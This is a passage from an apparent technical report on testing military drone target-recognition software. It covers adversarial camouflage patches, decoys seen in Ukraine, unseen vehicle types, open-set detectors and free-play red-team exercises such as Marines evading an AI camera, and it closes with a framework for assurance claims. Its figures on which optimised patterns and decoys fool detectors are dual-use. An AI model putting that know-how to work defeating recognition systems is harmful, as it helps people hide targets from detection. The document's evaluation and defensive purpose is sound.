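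Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patterns designed to hide full-size cars from a detector viewing them from above. In digital tests, patterns laid around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.5% on average. When printed, the roof pattern worked better, leaving the detector with 20% to 34% of its normal confidence. A digital search alone may therefore misidentify the most damaging attack. Woo and Lee assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector, an older design called YOLOv3. Their figures are closer to an upper limit for that detector than to a forecast of what a truck crew could do to an unfamiliar one.

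### Where a test team might cut the continuum

Camouflage ranges from branches, which aren't designed around any detector, to paint tuned to fool a particular one. The table lists some measured examples in roughly that order. The tests used different detectors, objects and scoring measures, so the table doesn't show that one kind of camouflage works better than another.

| Cover | Tuned to a detector? | Measured effect | Kind of test |
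|---|---|---|---|
| Branches and leaves on military vehicles | No | Score falls from 86.6 to 54.1 | Photographs of real vehicles |
| Netting on military vehicles | No | Score falls from 86.6 to 60.4 | Photographs of real vehicles |
| Plain white patch on an aircraft | No | Score falls from 99.99 to 68.6 | Edited photographs |
| Optimised patch on an aircraft | Yes | Score falls from 99.99 to 6.7 | Edited photographs |
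| Optimised layout of camouflage colours on clothing | Yes | Score falls from 0.70 to 0.26, compared with a random layout | Computer-generated people |
| Optimised pattern on a car roof | Yes | Confidence falls to 20–34% of normal | Printed pattern on a real car |

The aircraft figures come from *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (Wise and Plested, 2022), which used only five pictures and optimised a separate patch for each, so the exact numbers mean little. But the white patch accounts for about a third of the total loss, which shows that simply covering part of an object can cause much of it.

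A single design process can also move from one end of the range towards the other. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, the first stage matches a vehicle to its surroundings without using a detector. The second stage adjusts the camouflage to evade a known detector while keeping that look. The finished camouflage lowered a standard detection score by more than 38%. Someone looking at a painted vehicle might not be able to tell whether its designers had used the second stage.

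One option is to use the optimisation test's dividing line, between ordinary covers and patterns that somebody has tuned to a detector. This suits the way test teams work, because testing ordinary covers requires vehicles, nets and many days outdoors, while testing tuned patterns requires specialists with access to the model. It is harder to classify a transport unit that has five ordinary kinds of net and uses only the kind with which it loses the fewest trucks.

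In such a case, the team can test all five nets and report the highest failure rate instead of the average. It should then retest the worst net with fresh trials, because the highest of several measured rates tends to overstate the true rate. If the recogniser truly fails 20% of the time with every net, and the team runs 50 trials with each, the highest of the five measured rates will average about 27%.

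Another option is to draw the line between what a unit can do with materials it already has and what takes a laboratory. White paint then counts as ordinary variation, even if crews choose it with recognition software in mind. This line moves over time, because optimising a pattern takes expertise but anyone with the file and a large printer can reproduce it, as long as the colours come out right. Once a design circulates among crews, the team that tests ordinary covers should test it too.

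### Decoys change the mix of objects

Adding decoys can lower the share of declared targets that are real, even when the recogniser and its error rates stay the same. In an invented example, an area contains 100 real vehicles, and the recogniser detects 90% of them and mistakes 30% of decoys for real vehicles. If the enemy sets up 100 decoys, the recogniser declares 90 vehicles and 30 decoys as targets, so 75% of declared targets are real. With 400 decoys, it declares 90 vehicles and 120 decoys, so only 43% are real.

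With d for the share of real vehicles found, a for the share of decoys accepted and m for the number of decoys per real vehicle, the share of declared targets that are real is

d / (d + a × m)

Half the declared targets are decoys when the number of decoys per vehicle, m, equals d/a, which is three in this example. For 75% of the declared targets to be real with 400 decoys present, the developers would have to cut the acceptance rate from 30% to 7.5%.

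| Decoys | Real vehicles declared | Decoys declared | Declared targets that are real | Errors per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 30 | 75% | 20% |
| 300 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 25% |
| 400 | 90 | 120 | 43% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 300 | 23% | 28% |

The last column counts missed vehicles and accepted decoys together, as a share of all objects. This share can never exceed 30%, however many decoys the enemy adds, so a test report that gave only this figure would hide most of the problem. If testers report the two rates separately, readers can calculate the result for any number of decoys, much as the previous section reweighted failure rates for fog. Fog can be present in at most 100% of encounters, but the number of decoys per vehicle has no fixed maximum and is limited by the enemy's money, transport and people to set them up.

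The example also shows how decoys protect vehicles that the software has correctly found. Suppose the attacker has 120 drones and sends each one at a different declared target. With 100 decoys, the drones reach all 90 of the vehicles found. With 400 decoys and no way to choose among the 210 declared targets, they reach about 51 of those vehicles, and the other 39 survive.

An average acceptance rate also doesn't show which decoys fool the software. The 30% might mean that the software accepts every kind of decoy three times in ten, or that it always accepts three of the ten models on sale and never the other seven. In the second case, an enemy could quite easily learn which three models those are, because a wrecked decoy is good evidence that the decoy worked. It would then buy 400 decoys of those models, and only 18% of the declared targets would be real. Testers should therefore report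 the acceptance rate for each model of decoy they can obtain.

Developers could make the software stricter by raising its threshold. If that lowered the share of vehicles found to 70% and the share of decoys accepted to 10%, then 64% of the declared targets would be real with 400 decoys present. But the software would miss 30 vehicles instead of 10, even if the enemy removed the decoys. Checking each target with a second sensor may be better. If each sensor found 90% of vehicles and accepted 30% of decoys, and their mistakes were independent, 81 vehicles and 36 decoys would pass both checks, making 69% of the targets real. But a decoy maker who knows about both sensors will try to fool both with the same object.

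### Decoys seen in Ukraine

Russian inflatable vehicles and aircraft can now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real ones, according to *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026), which puts Russia's imports of such dummies, mostly from China, at about €110 million. *120 мільйонів на надувні літаки й танки* (24 Канал, 2026) gives a figure of at least $120 million since February 2022, but notes that the customs category also includes civilian products. Neither figure shows how many dummies are in the field or how many have fooled anyone.

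The best-documented decoys are drones. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed drones called Gerbera and Parodiya along with its armed Shaheds, one-way attack drones of Iranian design. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, explains that the decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly and makes them look enough like Shaheds for defenders to treat them as threats. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up 50% of the swarms, and links to a report in which the Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat put the share at about 40%. If defenders couldn't tell the two apart at all, between 50% and 60% of the drones they engaged would be armed.

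Whether such a mistake matters depends partly on what it costs. Maurin puts the price of a decoy at less than $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars, so Russia clearly gains when a decoy draws a missile. But Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, and a defender with plenty of Stings can afford to chase decoys. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable with Stings may therefore be far too expensive with missiles.

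Russia's decoy drones are meant to fool air defences in general. The published figures give the share of decoys among the drones Russia launched, not how recognition software responded to them. Maurin thinks decoys could also overload or mislead automated classifiers, but calls this "my proposal, not an observed result". The admission is more credible because Maurin founded a company that develops decoys and so has an interest in claiming that they work.

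In November 2026, a Ukrainian Telegram channel published pictures of mannequins in military gear at fake air-defence positions along roads in occupied territory, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026). The channel's analysts thought this was "likely" an attempt to counter drones that pick their own targets. That is a reasonable guess about Russian intentions, since a person with a clear picture may notice that a soldier never moves, while software that judges single frames can't. But the report describes a sighting of decoys and contains no evidence of a drone attacking one.

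The dummy rocket launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found was meant to deceive human observers. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* (2 December 2026) reports that Russian troops place such dummies in view near real weapons that are much better hidden. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the source and may stop at the first launcher they see. The brigade's spokesman also described a damaged tank that Russian troops had disguised as the one that had been firing, while the working tank stood in a separate shelter nearby.

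Placing an obvious decoy near a hidden target can cause both a false alarm and a missed target. If a drone's software stops searching once it has found something, the decoy makes it more likely to miss the real target. Testing camouflage and decoys separately would not reveal this. Testers would need to put an obvious decoy and a well-hidden vehicle in the same area and record whether the drone goes on to find the vehicle after detecting the decoy.

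None of these reports gives the share of decoys that software accepted, which is required for the calculation above. Combat records could supply this figure but are likely to understate it. Units can record the decoys they recognise, but a unit that destroys a convincing decoy may never find out, and will record a destroyed launcher. The decoys that fooled the software completely are then missing from the count of errors, and some are counted as successes. Tests avoid this problem when the testers set up the decoys themselves, because they know which objects are real.

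### What missile-defence testers say about countermeasures

Missile-defence engineers have worked on decoys for decades. Above the atmosphere, there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it can follow the same path as a heavy warhead, and the defence has to tell the two apart in some other way. Testers of these defences, like testers of a truck-hunting drone, have to decide which enemy deceptions to include, although the sensors and software differ.

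DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reviews the US missile defense system every year. According to its report for the 2025 fiscal year, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the weapons that protect the US homeland have demonstrated that they can defend it against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures". This claim is limited to a particular size of attack and kind of deception, and it depends on support from the full network of sensors. An assurance argument for a drone could be limited in the same way, for example to a detection rate for trucks under standard netting with no more than one decoy per truck.

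The statement also has a weakness, because the public report doesn't define "simple". A reader can't tell whether the claim covers a particular balloon or jammer, and an enemy has no reason to use only what it covers. DOT&E planned to give more detail in a classified version, which may answer the question for officials but not for outsiders. In the drone's case, the argument could include a list of the nets and decoys the testers used.

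DOT&E acknowledges that flight tests, ground tests and simulations have all covered only a limited variety of realistic countermeasures. The agency that develops the system often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability, at the expense of realism. Simulations could fill some of the gaps, but they need independent checks that they represent countermeasures properly. Those checks depend partly on data from realistic flight tests, so a shortage of such tests weakens the simulations as well.

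DOT&E has noted since the 2021 fiscal year that adversaries develop new threats faster than the United States develops targets and computer models to represent them. Combat has provided some evidence that the tests did not. DOT&E analysed how US systems performed in real events during 2025 and used the results to identify features to add to its tests. But it has no access to the US Army's data on how the Patriot air-defence system performs in Ukraine.

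To help testing catch up with new threats, DOT&E recommends "parametric" targets, which have adjustable features, instead of a new target for each threat that intelligence agencies report. Testers of a truck-hunting drone could do this cheaply with an inflatable tank and an adjustable heater. Suppose the software accepts 90% of real vehicles, 5% of cold decoys, 30% of lukewarm ones and 80% of those as warm as a running engine (all invented figures). With 400 decoys around 100 real vehicles, the share of declared targets that are real would be 82% if the decoys were cold, 43% if they were lukewarm and 22% if they were as warm as a running engine. If the enemy fields a warmer decoy next year, the testers can estimate its effect from existing results, provided that it differs from the tested decoys mainly in heat.

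## New enemy equipment and tactics: testing for what has not been seen

Testers can adjust the heat of an inflatable tank because they already know heat matters, but they can't adjust a feature nobody has thought of or photograph a vehicle the enemy hasn't built yet.

A random sample of Russian road traffic from April 2026 contains only what was on the road that month. A larger sample would include more of the rare vehicles, but even pictures of every vehicle in Ukraine in April wouldn't show one that left the factory in June. As with the white stripes, reweighting can't raise a share of zero. The same is true of tactics: if no unit had yet carried fuel on motorcycles, the sample would have no motorcycles with fuel cans to test on.

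### How software labels a vehicle that is not on its list

Traditional classifiers have to put every input into one of the classes they learned in training, as the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains. A common last step, called softmax, turns the label scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a picture scores 4 for "T-72 tank", 1 for "BMP-2 infantry vehicle" and 0 for "truck". The software raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1. It then divides each result by their sum and reports a T-72 with 94% confidence.

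Now suppose the picture shows a new vehicle that fits every label much worse, so that the scores are 1, −2 and −3. The software still reports a T-72 with 94% confidence, because softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the scores, not on how well any label fits. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) points out that an unknown object close to a known class can therefore receive a confidence near 100%.

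Software that searches a whole scene may also ignore the new object, as *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) notes. A new enemy vehicle can therefore be mislabeled or missed.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how often a network mistakes vehicles it has not seen at a given radar angle for types it has seen at that angle. The network trained on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle with the radar pointed down at 15°, but on only 30 of those types at 60°. Shaya then tested it at 60° on the other ten types, and repeated the experiment until every type had been left out. The network labeled 89.5% of these test images as one of the 30 types, compared with 75% for random guessing. It labeled 9% correctly, while a network trained on no vehicles at 60° labeled 22.4% correctly.

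Both networks had the same number of training pictures of each type, so the ten missing types did worse because only the other 30 had pictures at 60°. Shaya's explanation is that the network learned to associate the look of a 60° picture with those 30 types. An army could cause the same problem by collecting winter pictures only of the vehicles it already knows. The network at least had the right label for the ten types, which were missing only at 60°, but it would have no right label for a completely new type.

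### How often to expect an unseen type

While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how often something new will turn up. If n is the number of sightings so far and N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once among them, the share of future sightings that will be of unseen types is about

N₁ / n

If 10 vehicle types appear exactly once in 500 sightings, the estimated chance that the next sighting will show a new type is 10/500, or 2%. If a sighting picked at random from the 500 had come last, it would have shown a new type only if no other sighting showed that type, which is true of 10 of the 500. The next sighting should have about the same chance of showing a new type.

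The estimate is rough. Another 500 sightings of the same traffic might easily include 6 or 15 such types, which would give 1.2% or 3%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the method's worst-case squared error at about 0.61/n to 0.62/n, where n is the number of sightings. With 500 sightings, the typical error is about 3.5 percentage points for the least favourable mix of types. The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If 60 of the vehicles have different home-made armour cages and testers count each one as its own type, the estimate rises from 2% to 14%.

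The method assumes that the sightings are independent and that future ones come from the same distribution. Suppose the enemy now equips a whole brigade with a new variant of armoured vehicle and sends it to this sector, so that 30% of sightings are of an unseen type instead of 2%. Nobody could have predicted this from the first 500 sightings, because they contain no information about what a factory was building. The estimate doesn't rise afterwards either, because the new variant appears about 150 times in the next 500 sightings. It therefore isn't one of the types seen exactly once, and the formula again gives 2% or less.

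Convoys cause a similar error even without new equipment. If rare vehicles travel in groups of four, they show up four times or not at all, and the formula may give an estimate of zero. Testers can correct for this by counting each convoy as one sighting. That correction doesn't work for the brigade, because its arrival changes the distribution.

The 2% is still useful as an estimate of how often unseen types ordinarily appear, such as captured vehicles or rare civilian trucks. Testers can put it into the formula for netted trucks, with unseen types in place of netting. If the recogniser fails on 60% of unseen types and 3.3% of everything else (invented figures), the overall failure rate is 4.4% when unseen types make up 2% of sightings, and 20.3% after the brigade arrives. Intelligence on enemy production is a better guide to the share of unseen types than past sightings are. Testers also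 need to estimate the failure rate on unseen types, and they can get some evidence about it from vehicles they already have.

### Leaving out a known type

The usual method is to train the recogniser without any pictures of one known type of equipment, then test it on that type. Scherreik and Rigling (2015), in *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images*, did this early on with infrared pictures of wheeled vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and tanks.

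*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent test, which used a US Army collection of infrared pictures with 11 types of target. One network labels each picture, and a second scores how well the picture matches that label. If the combined score is too low, the software reports an unknown object. Some target types were left out of training, and neither network was trained on any of them.

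Cuellar and colleagues measured the result by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen picture of a known type scores higher than a randomly chosen one of an unknown type. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

| Types in training | Types left out | AUC of the new method | AUC of three older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mixed types | Pickup, SUV, T-72 tank, ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun | 0.90 | 0.56–0.80 |
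| Five tracked types | Six wheeled types | 0.79 | 0.53–0.67 |
| Six wheeled types | Five tracked types | 0.87 | 0.45–0.80 |

The choice of left-out types matters. One of the older methods, which rejects pictures on which a well-trained recogniser has low confidence, scored 0.80 in the first and third tests but only 0.53 in the second. Testers who ran only the first test would not have learned that the method was almost useless for rejecting wheeled vehicles after training on tracked ones.

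For a claim about new types, the sample size is the number of types, not the number of pictures. Even if a recogniser correctly handled all 11 types when each was left out of training in turn, that would show with 95% confidence only that it fails on no more than about 24% of types. This also assumes that the next enemy vehicle is like a random draw from the same collection, but engineers who design a vehicle to survive drones have good reason to make it different from its predecessors.

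Testers also have to decide what the right answer is. A drone that hunts trucks should label a new truck as a truck. If the drone has to tell Russian vehicles from Ukrainian ones, it should probably report the same truck as unknown. These aims conflict, because developers improve the first by making the recogniser more tolerant of differences and the second by making it less tolerant. An assurance argument should therefore give the failure rate for the answer the mission needs, along with the list of types left out.

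### Extended operating conditions

Radar researchers have tested recognisers on changed conditions since the 1990s. Their standard data set, MSTAR, consists of radar images of ten military vehicles, released by the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the standard test, the recogniser trains on images taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal, then must identify the same vehicles at 15°. Networks now score about 99%. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to idealised conditions.

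The "extended operating conditions" are harder. In the form used by *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), recognisers are trained at 17° and tested at angles of up to 45°, or tested on versions of the BMP-2 and the T-72 that differ from those in training. The version test is the closest to meeting a new variant. A good result supports a claim about variants that differ from the training vehicles about as much as the test vehicles do, but not about a vehicle with a new hull.

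Shaya found that viewing angle alone has a large effect on accuracy. With the amount of training data held fixed, average accuracy on the 40 civilian types was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. A weapon can usually measure its own viewing angle, so developers can program it to defer to a person when that angle is far from those in the training data. It has no comparable way to measure how different an enemy vehicle is from those in the training set.

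Changing the scenery reduced accuracy even more, from 96.8% on new pictures of the two scenes used in training to 22.8% on pictures of three other scenes. This was partly because the network had learned the background. In a test that mixed all the scenes, it identified the correct vehicle type 63.3% of the time with the vehicle blanked out, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

This problem also affects leave-one-type-out tests. If each vehicle type stood in its own patch of grass, a recogniser might flag the missing type because the grass was unfamiliar, and the test would look like a success. Testers can check for this by blanking out the vehicles and checking whether the recogniser still flags the images.

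An experimental US Air Force recogniser failed under a change of this kind, and its confidence did not reveal the failure. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, it first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said that it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence implied 90% accuracy.

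Air Force Times dates the case to 2021 and describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test with a new sensor. No enemy was involved, and Simpson blamed the training data. The public account doesn't give the number of pictures, so the 25% is only an anecdotal figure for one early system. Still, the case shows that a rule such as "hold fire below 80% confidence" can fail completely when conditions change.

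### Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs

A weapon could instead check separately whether a picture is unlike the training data and, if so, hand the decision to an operator or hold fire. Nobody would need to predict what the enemy will build. Researchers call recognisers with this kind of check open-set recognisers, and the method Cuellar and colleagues tested is one example.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, examined whether such flags coincide with errors. The researchers, most of them at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks to recognise ten military vehicles from simulated radar images with added noise. Their detector compares a new image with the training images, using the numbers the network computes just before it chooses a label. It flags the new image if it is further from its nearest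 training image than 99% of the training images are from their own nearest neighbours. The ranges below are for four networks they studied closely.

| Test pictures | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, at similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
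| Photographs of small objects, and pure noise | 100% | No correct label exists |

The flags were a poor guide to errors. The detector flagged most of the noiseless simulated pictures for three of the four networks, though the networks identified nearly all of them correctly. For the most accurate network, it flagged 432 of 1,345 real pictures at similar angles. An operator who checked all 432 would have found 96 errors and missed another 76 in pictures the detector had treated as familiar.

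The perfect score in the last row is little help in predicting what would happen with a new tank, because photographs of small objects look nothing like radar images of vehicles, whereas a new tank looks a lot like an old one. The experiment did not test a new type of military vehicle.

*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tested a system on unknown targets, using simulated radar profiles of aircraft under jamming. The system accepted 99.75% of the known aircraft and had an AUC of 0.905 for distinguishing known aircraft from unknown ones. If both figures come from the same score, it must also have accepted at least 9% of the unknown aircraft, because otherwise the AUC would have been higher. It may have accepted far more, since the AUC doesn't show the share accepted at any particular threshold.

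The number of flags also depends on how much unseen equipment the enemy fields. Suppose a detector flags 80% of unseen types and 5% of familiar ones (invented figures), and drones see 1,000 vehicles a day. If 2% are of unseen types, an operator has to check 65 pictures. After the brigade with the new variant arrives, the number rises to 275. An operator with time for only 100 would leave most of them unchecked.

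Holding fire is worthwhile because it protects civilians in unusual vehicles, but it also protects any soldier whose vehicle looks strange enough. Crews who discovered this could paint zebra stripes on their trucks to avoid being fired on. Testers should therefore treat a detector's holding fire as evidence about false alarms, and count the enemy vehicles it spares as missed targets.

### Opposing forces free to improvise

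American operational testers base much of their simulated enemy on intelligence. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, a joint office with the Defense Intelligence Agency improved the representation of 77 new and emerging threats and targets in the 2025 fiscal year. The office also forecasts what enemies may build next. This approach is sensible for a foreign missile that takes ten years to develop, but it is less likely to anticipate something a crew can do in an afternoon.

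*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends giving testers and developers common simulation tools, possibly including models of enemy threats. This would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but if all programmes test against the same models, they may all overlook the same enemy trick.

In a free-play exercise, the opposing force gets a goal and decides for itself how to reach it. The best-known example involving recognition software comes from Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Phil Root, then deputy director of a DARPA science office, told Scharre about a robotic system for detecting people who approach a squad of soldiers. For six days, its engineers gathered training data from Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach and touch the robot undetected.

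All eight Marines evaded the AI camera, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) gives the distance as 300 yards. Both articles draw on Scharre's book, so they confirm what it says but are not independent evidence of what happened. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023, and it is an even poorer guide to current systems.

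The exercise was nevertheless a good test of that system because it showed that the software would not detect everyone who approached on foot. A test on a random sample from the previous six days would probably have produced an excellent detection rate, because the sample would have contained only people walking.

The exercise doesn't give a failure rate. If the eight approaches had been independent random trials, eight successes would imply that at least 69% of such approaches succeed, at 95% confidence. But the pairs moved together, and the Marines chose their methods because they expected them to work. Nobody knows how often a real enemy would use methods such as somersaulting. The exercise also doesn't bound how badly the system could fail, because the Marines had no reason to look for anything worse once they had found a way through.

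If the system had detected all eight, the test would have shown only that eight people with one day and a cardboard box could not evade it. Such a result is more informative if testers record how long the opposing force had, what it knew about the software, and whether it could see which attempts had worked. A team that spends a month watching the recogniser's output is a much closer match for a transport unit that sees which trucks come back.

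Free play is better at finding new tactics than new equipment. Marines can improvise with a box but can't build a new armoured vehicle, so to test for new equipment, testers still need intelligence forecasts and vehicle types left out of training. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that AI components whose workings testers can't inspect lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". Improvisation adds tested scenarios, but only ones the participants can act out.

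The other tests can then cover the tricks that the opposing force finds. Once someone has got through in a box, testers can run a few hundred approaches with boxes of different sizes, on different routes and in different light, and measure how often the system fails. They can also use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how complete their list of tricks is. Suppose several teams work separately and submit 30 reports of successful tricks in total, 12 of which describe a trick that nobody else reported. About 40% of the next team's reports would probably be new. That estimate applies only to teams much like the earlier ones, and a real enemy will have more time and far more reason to keep trying.

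## Deciding which claim covers each case

Once testers know how often a netted truck or a person in a box gets past the software, the evaluator has to decide where that result belongs in the assurance argument. The evaluator can widen the random-sample claim, widen the worst-case claim, add a separate claim for known countermeasures, or exclude the case and state the exclusion as a limit on use. None of these options suits every case, and most weapons will probably need all four.

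### Updating the random sample from the field

Testers can treat the enemy's behaviour as part of the conditions of use. If reports from the front show stripes on a tenth of the trucks, a tenth of the trials use striped trucks. This gives commanders a single failure rate to plan with, based on the enemy's actual behaviour.

The main weakness is delay. Suppose a drone misses 3% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, and the share of trucks with stripes rises from 2% in the first month to 10% in the second and 30% in the third (all invented figures). The drone's true failure rates are 3.7%, 6.7% and 14.1%. Testers who rely on the previous month's share will report 6.7% in the third month, less than half the true rate.

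Faster reports would only partly help, because the drone's records undercount the trucks it misses, as they do in fog. Stripes would make up 21% of those records in the third month instead of 30%, which gives an estimate of about 11%, well short of 14.1%. This option therefore suits changes slower than the updates, such as a gradual shift in civilian traffic, and changes that people can count without the drone.

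### Withstanding everything the enemy can afford

The worst-case claim could instead cover every physical action within the enemy's means, so nobody would have to predict the enemy's next trick. Even if crews change their paint, the claim would need revising only when the enemy gains money, materials or skill.

But a crew can throw a $50 tarpaulin over its truck or park it in a barn. A drone can't recognise a truck hidden from its camera, however good its software, so the claim would be false for every drone that relies on a camera. A team also can't search "everything that costs less than $500", because nobody can list what that includes.

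The worst-case claim is useful when somebody can precisely describe the set it covers, such as every printed panel of up to one square metre that a crew could fix to a truck's door. A team can search those patterns by computer, print the most damaging ones and fly over them.

### A claim with a list and an expiry date

A third kind of claim, which can be called a countermeasure claim, would state that, until a given date, the system fails at no more than a given rate under each countermeasure on a list. Testers put each net in turn on every truck, run random trials, and compare the highest failure rate with the limit. The claim doesn't depend on how many crews use each net, so it still holds if every crew switches to the most effective one.

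Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 20% and the list has five countermeasures. With 100 trials per countermeasure, the system passes each test at 95% confidence if it fails in 13 trials or fewer. Having five tests doesn't mean each one needs a stricter standard. The claim requires the system to pass all five, and if its true failure rate against any countermeasure is 20% or more, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test.

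A good system may still fail these tests. If its true failure rate is 10% under each countermeasure, it has an 88% chance of passing each test but only about a 52% chance of passing all five. Running 200 trials for each countermeasure and allowing up to 30 failures in each raises its chance of passing all five to about 95%, but testing the whole claim then takes 1,000 trials.

The claim can go out of date if new software changes the failure rates or a new countermeasure makes the list incomplete. If new countermeasures appear at random, once every four months on average, the chance that the list is still complete is 78% after one month, 47% after three and 22% after six. An expiry date limits how long people can rely on an old list, but does not ensure that the list stays complete until then. The programme therefore also needs to specify events that end the claim early, such as a confirmed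 sighting of a new kind of net.

Official documents already contain parts of this idea. The Department of Defense's test manual requires the programme manager to set criteria that trigger further tests after fielding. ISO/PAS 8800, the international standards body's document on AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024), includes a section on "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument". Neither provision sets a date on which a claim lapses unless somebody renews it.

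### Stating a limit on use

A programme can also declare that a weapon is not approved for a particular case. This is honest, takes little effort, and lets the commander send something else. But the limit is useful only if the operator can tell when it applies. An operator can follow "do not search when visibility is below 500 metres" by checking the weather, but cannot follow "do not use against trucks in deceptive paint", because they learn about the paint only if the drone finds the truck.

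Even a limit that people can obey has a drawback, because an enemy who notices that the drones stay on the ground in dense fog will move in dense fog. The limit prevents false alarms and stops the commander from assuming a road is empty because the drone detected nothing, but trucks moving in the fog still go undetected. If a programme excludes every hard case, its drone will be approved only for plain trucks on open roads in clear weather, and the enemy will try to avoid those conditions.

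### Five questions in order

An evaluator can choose among these options by asking five questions about each case.

1. **Does the frequency depend on the system's weakness?** If it doesn't, the case belongs under the random-sample claim, with its natural share. If it does, or if nobody can tell, go on to question 2.
2. **Is there field data?** If people have seen the enemy do it, and in enough detail for testers to reproduce it, put it on the list for the countermeasure claim. If not, go on to question 3.
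3. **Can the set of enemy actions be bounded?** If somebody can describe a set that a team can search, make a worst-case claim about that set. Whatever lies outside it goes on to question 4.
4. **Can the system recognise the case and stop?** If the software or its operator can do so reliably, exclude the case with an enforceable limit on use. If not, exclude it anyway and state that nothing enforces the limit.
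5. **Who accepts what is left?** Name one official for each case, including the cases that have a claim.

The first question is the response test, which distinguishes a natural change from an enemy's choice. The options are ordered from most to least informative for a commander, starting with an overall failure rate and ending with an exclusion, which provides no evidence of how well the weapon performs.

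The fifth question applies to every case because each claim still allows some failures. A countermeasure claim of "under 20%" allows the drone to miss nearly one netted truck in five, and somebody has to decide whether the mission can tolerate that.

The fourth question needs its own test because a mechanism that can stop the system may act too late or conflict with other mechanisms. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated how human drivers and automatic safety mechanisms respond to attacks on a widely used system's perception. They stress that interventions have to be timely and that developers need to resolve conflicts between them. In a drone, one mechanism might hold fire over an unfamiliar vehicle while another hands the decision to an operator who is busy with a different drone.

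The Department of Defense's manual requires test organisations to support monitoring of fielded systems, for example with automatic alerts, ways to disengage, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

### Working one drone through the questions

A hypothetical drone searches roads with an ordinary camera and flags military trucks to an operator, who authorises every strike. The commander needs it to miss fewer than 20% of the trucks it flies over, whichever known trick the truck crews use to avoid detection.

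Fog comes up in two cases. Fog that happens to be there when a truck drives past doesn't depend on the drone, so it belongs under the random-sample claim. The testers fly 1,000 passes drawn at random from the region's traffic and weather, and the drone misses 33 trucks, which supports the "under 5%" claim.

An enemy's decision to wait for fog depends on the drone's weakness, and field reports show Russian troops doing this, so it goes on the countermeasure list. The testers fly 200 passes in fog, and the drone misses 24 trucks. The limit for this test is 30 misses, which leaves some margin for the similarity between passes flown on the same morning.

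Standard netting is a simple case because crews already use it and testers can buy or capture the nets. Decoys go on the same list, but testers measure false alarms for them and apply a separate limit to the share of each decoy model that the software accepts.

Optimised paint has to be treated as two cases, full-body paint and smaller panels. Suppose nobody has reported either in the field, so the evaluator moves to the third question. The attack team searches patterns for the whole truck and finds one that hides it on nine passes out of ten, so a worst-case claim about full-body paint is false. The team then searches panels of up to one square metre and finds none that makes the drone miss more than 20% of trucks, which supports a worst-case claim about panels of that size. Full-body paint goes on to the fourth question. The software can't recognise the pattern and stop, because it detects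 nothing on the road, so an official has to accept the risk or keep the drone out of service.

New vehicles and new tactics also reach the fourth question, because nobody can list them in advance. The software may flag some new vehicles for the operator to check, but it has no comparable way to detect a new tactic, such as moving fuel on motorcycles that it was never trained to find. Both are exclusions until someone first sees them. After that, testers can reproduce the vehicle or tactic and add it to the list.

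| Case | Claim | Evidence | Stated limit | Expiry | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
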